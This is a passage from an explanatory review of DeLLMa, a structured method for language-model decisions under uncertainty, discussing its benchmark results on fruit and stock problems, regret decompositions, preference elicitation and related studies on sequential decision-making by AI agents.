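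Small open models produced some of the strangest results. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 60.0% on stocks with zero-shot prompting, more than twice GPT-4's score and close to DeLLMa's. Meta says Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, so the data may include some news from the month in question. The model may also just have favoured the right stocks. On fruit, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 58.3% zero-shot and solved six of the seven problems with six fruits, as well as the one with all seven. These small models seem unlikely to be much better than GPT-4 at planning investments or harvests.

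Changing one setting moved DecisionFlow's score by as much as 24 percentage points. With GPT-4o on the fruit problems, Chen and colleagues got 76.7% when they kept the three most important factors for each option, 52.5% when they kept two, and 59.2% when they kept them all. They report the 76.7% as their main result, and they too chose the setting on the same problems they used for the final score.

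## What does DeLLMa mean for trusting language models with decisions?

Liu and colleagues built DeLLMa on the view that language models forecast reasonably well but make poor decisions from their forecasts. This is less true of recent models than it was of GPT-4. When given time to reason, the stronger ones mostly choose actions that fit their stated forecasts. Most of their remaining errors come from inaccurate forecasts, which DeLLMa's final calculation can't correct.

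### Wrong beliefs and wrong actions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They showed each model a table of past cases and one new case. In one conversation they asked for the probability that the new case was positive. In another they stated the penalties for a false positive and a false negative, and asked whether to label the case positive. They had generated the data themselves, so they knew the true probability and the best decision.

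They score a decision by its regret, which is how much more it costs on average than the best decision:

$$R_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{L(a^{\hat p}, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a, p^*) - L(a^{\hat p}, p^*)}_{\text{optimization residual}}$$

Here *L(a, p\*)* is the average loss from action *a* under the true probability *p\**. *a\** is the best action, *â* is the action the model chose, and *a^p̂* is the action that would be best if the model's stated probability were correct.

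Suppose a false positive has a loss of 7 and a false negative has a loss of 3, so a positive label is the better choice only when the probability of a positive case is above 70%. If the true probability is 60%, the average loss is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for a positive label and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for a negative one. A model that estimates 80% and chooses the positive label has a belief loss of 1 and a residual of 0. If it estimates 60% but still chooses the positive label, the belief loss is 0 and the residual is 1. If it estimates 80% but chooses the negative label, the belief loss is 1 and the residual is −1, so the two mistakes cancel out.

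The cases had zero, one, three or five yes-or-no features, and the researchers tried nine combinations of costs. With no features or one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort made no errors at all. The next table gives results with five features, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible regret. (Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
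|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | None | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

A program that always takes the action implied by the model's stated probability would remove the residual and leave only the belief loss. The belief-loss column therefore shows how each model would do with a final calculation like DeLLMa's, if the program also had the correct costs. Regret would fall by more than half for GPT-5.5 without reasoning and by two thirds for Qwen, but GPT-5.5 with reasoning would gain little. Gemini 3.5 Flash would do worse, because its actual choices were better than the ones its stated probabilities implied. These figures may make the program look slightly better than it is, since the researchers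 averaged five answers to get each stated probability.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 sometimes makes choices that don't fit the probability, even when it doesn't have to recall its own probability estimate. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability and the costs but not the data, its choice failed to match the probability about 12% of the time. With medium reasoning, it matched every time.

The strongest models' belief errors are also less serious than they look. In the generated data, the probability depends only on how many features are present, but the prompt doesn't say so. Many models seem to have used only the past cases that matched the new one exactly. When the researchers rescored the answers against the frequencies in those exact matches, GPT-5.5 with reasoning's regret fell from 0.021 to about zero.

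Counting exact matches is still a weak method here because the ten combinations with exactly two of the five features share 50 rows, or only about five each. GPT-5.5 seems to have chosen a poor way to estimate the probability and then acted on the result almost perfectly, so a better final calculation wouldn't help.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a similar pattern in a test with money at stake. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They selected the contracts so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the contract.

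The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but every model's estimates were too high. The average estimate stayed above 50% even after the models were given feedback on their failures. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to accept fewer contracts and earned more. "Rational" is a fairly loose standard, because Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's utility function from its choices, which allows some models to be more cautious than others. But if a model estimates a 70% chance of success when the real chance is 50%, even an exact calculation will value the contract at 40 cents when it is worth nothing.

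One training experiment supports DeLLMa's approach of carrying forecasts into the decision. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to give more accurate probabilities of severe hail, which reduced its belief loss by 0.125. Total regret fell by only 0.024 when they asked for a warning decision in a separate conversation, but by 0.111 when the model could still see its own forecast.

Neither group tested DeLLMa, and both gave the models problems with two options and stated payoffs. A farmer with a market report first has to work out what is uncertain and how good each outcome would be. Recent models may still benefit from structure in those steps, but these experiments didn't test that.

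### Can a user find the faulty step?

People may need to see how a model reached a decision, even when the model decides well. Liu and colleagues argue that understanding a decision helps people judge its quality, decide whether to trust it, and improve whichever component caused a bad result. A farmer given a direct answer can only accept or reject it, but one who uses DeLLMa and thinks the drought forecast is too pessimistic can change that rating and run the method again.

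The choice between apples and grapefruit, one of the paper's three success stories, is a good test of this argument. DeLLMa chose apples, which brought in more revenue than grapefruit the following year. But the outcome GPT-4 ranked highest was planting apples in a scenario where the price and yield of grapefruit both rise. Apple revenue would have to grow by about 140% to match what grapefruit already brought in, and grapefruit would earn even more in this scenario. GPT-4 never compares the two revenues in its explanation.

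So DeLLMa gave the right answer with reasoning that doesn't support it. This counts as a success in the accuracy score, and readers can find the problem only by checking the visible steps. The example supports the case for auditability, but it also casts some doubt on the method's results.

Finding such a mistake takes work. For two fruits, the forecast consists of 18 ratings in ordinary words, which a farmer could check in a few minutes. The utilities are harder to check because they come from five rankings of 32 outcomes each, or 2,480 pairwise comparisons, and have no unit such as dollars. A farmer can see that one outcome scored 0.8 and another 0.3 without knowing whether that gap is reasonable. The forecast is easier to check, but it mattered least for GPT-4, whose accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced its forecasts with equal probabilities.

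Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether users can catch such errors. Their human study asked people which imagined outcomes they preferred, which doesn't test whether they can spot a bad ranking in a finished analysis. Researchers could test this directly by giving people DeLLMa runs with known mistakes, counting how many they find, and comparing the results with those of people who see only a chain-of-thought answer.

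### Whose preferences are they?

In DeLLMa, the user states a goal in a sentence or two, and the model ranks the outcomes. If the goal is open to interpretation, the ranking depends partly on how the model weighs different considerations. This matters little for a farmer who just wants revenue.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied that weighting in four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked the model for the probability of the condition, then calculated which penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral best explained its choices. Their formula is closely related to Bradley-Terry and has the same form when there are only two options, but they fitted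 it to choices between actions instead of rankings of outcomes.

The models described their own priorities poorly. The priorities they reported accounted for 24% to 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. Priorities inferred from the decisions themselves accounted for 61% to 82%, though deriving them this way gives them a built-in advantage. The gap almost disappeared for Llama 4 Scout, but for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported priorities accounted for 28% of decisions at best, compared with 82% for the inferred ones.

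Yamin and colleagues found that when they told models which priorities to use, the models' implied priorities usually moved in the requested direction, but often too far or not far enough. GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Giving models a probability also changed their implied priorities, making them less willing to defer. Evidently, trying to change only a model's beliefs or only its preferences can change both.

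A patient choosing between a risky operation and years of medication may give side effects more weight than the model does, and the model may describe its assumptions incorrectly when asked. This is a serious problem, but DeLLMa offers a possible remedy. The patient could rank some outcomes personally, because the Bradley-Terry program works the same way whoever makes the comparisons. In the published tests of DeLLMa's decisions, the model did all the ranking.

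Even a patient's own ranking would leave out how much better one outcome is than another. A small stock problem in *PlanU* shows how much this can matter. One stock always earns 0.9, while the other has a 60% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing. The safe stock is better on average, at 0.9 against 0.6, yet *PlanU* reports that DeLLMa did poorly on this problem.

DeLLMa's ranking step could produce this mistake. In ten typical states, the risky stock succeeds six times and fails four times. In a ranking of all 20 outcomes, its outcomes take the top six places and the bottom four, with the safe stock's ten in between. If scores depend only on these places and are symmetrical around the middle, the risky stock gets the higher average.

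### When one decision leads to another

DeLLMa makes a single decision, whereas an AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions and has to deal with the results of each one before choosing the next.

*PlanU* also tests DeLLMa on such a task, using Mistral-7B, a small open model. The agent had to stack blocks in a given order, but each action had a 20% chance of failing and leaving the blocks as they were. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the calculated chance that a perfect plan works if the agent carries it out once, with no retries.

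| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa | 59.5% | 9.2% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 51.4% | 27.6% | 13.1% | 0% |
| PlanU | 100% | 80.3% | 55.9% | 21.7% |
| Perfect plan, no retries | 64% | 41% | 26% | 17% |

DeLLMa came close to the best a fixed plan could do on two-step tasks but fell far below it on longer ones, so unreliable actions explain only part of the failure. PlanU beat the fixed-plan figures throughout because it tries actions in the environment and learns from the results.

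However, the test is weak evidence about DeLLMa's own calculation. The example prompt asks Mistral-7B to list the unknowns, rate their likelihood and then write a whole plan. It has no step for ranking outcomes or calculating expected utility, so the method that failed was closer to chain-of-thought with forecasts added.

Research on scientific experiments suggests that language models have a more basic difficulty with repeated decisions. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose batches of experiments over several rounds. The seven datasets covered problems such as improving a protein or finding good conditions for a chemical reaction. To do well, a model has to explore to some extent, testing unfamiliar options partly to learn about them.

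The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but they kept choosing experiments close to those already in the prompt. They also changed their beliefs too much after seeing new results. Explicitly telling them to explore made no difference. They explored again when the researchers removed the list of past results and let them reach the data only through a statistical tool, but the effect on performance was mixed. On average, no set-up beat the best statistical method.

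This resembles the complaint by Liu and colleagues that models echo whatever the prompt contains, and it was observed in much newer models. DeLLMa wouldn't necessarily fix it, because the background information stays in the prompt while the model forecasts and ranks. Its decision rule also has a gap, because an agent that ran DeLLMa afresh at each step would pick whatever looked best immediately, unless its utilities somehow included the value of what it might learn.

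*Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) handles repeated decisions in a way much closer to DeLLMa's original idea. A program reduces each conversation to a short list of facts, such as which checks a support agent has already made. It estimates from past records how likely each action is to work, and the person running the agent sets the costs. A standard algorithm then finds the course of action with the lowest total cost over the whole task. The language model handles only the turns that the program can't. Vatsa and Eiers call this combination a "Bellman language model", after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

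Their most relevant result comes from a simulated coding task in which they knew the true probabilities. They asked a model to estimate these probabilities and gave its estimates to the algorithm. The resulting decisions were as good as those made with the true probabilities, and better than the model's own. Here the model's estimates were good enough to support good decisions, but the model failed to use that information when it made its own, as DeLLMa's designers would predict.

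The headline results are impressive but provide less evidence about the value of expected utility. In simulated telephone support, the method raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, from 29% to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 already solved 96% of tasks alone, so the method mainly saved money by removing about 98% of its model calls. Vatsa and Eiers found that success depended on making every check, in almost any order. Qwen had usually failed by handing the customer to a human too early, so a simple checklist might have produced much of the gain.

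The approach separates beliefs from goals, so a company that cares about dollars instead of customers' time can change the costs and rerun the algorithm with the same probabilities. But it needs decisions that recur often, and a farmer who chooses a crop once a year won't have hundreds of past conversations to learn from. It also helped little with fixing software bugs, where most of the work is writing code.

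### Uses outside the laboratory

Liu and colleagues call for field tests and for human analysts to stay involved, and they warn that the current version can consider only a few options. This caution is sensible because the published results cover only seven fruits and seven stocks.

In a July 2025 interview, Neiswanger said he hoped this research would help with decisions in medicine and business. The DeLLMa paper includes no medical test, and its closest thing to a business test is the one on stocks. A medical version would also need a different probability scale. When the only two possibilities are that a patient has a disease or doesn't, the lowest probability the current scale allows is 14%, and doctors often order tests for dangerous conditions that are much less likely.
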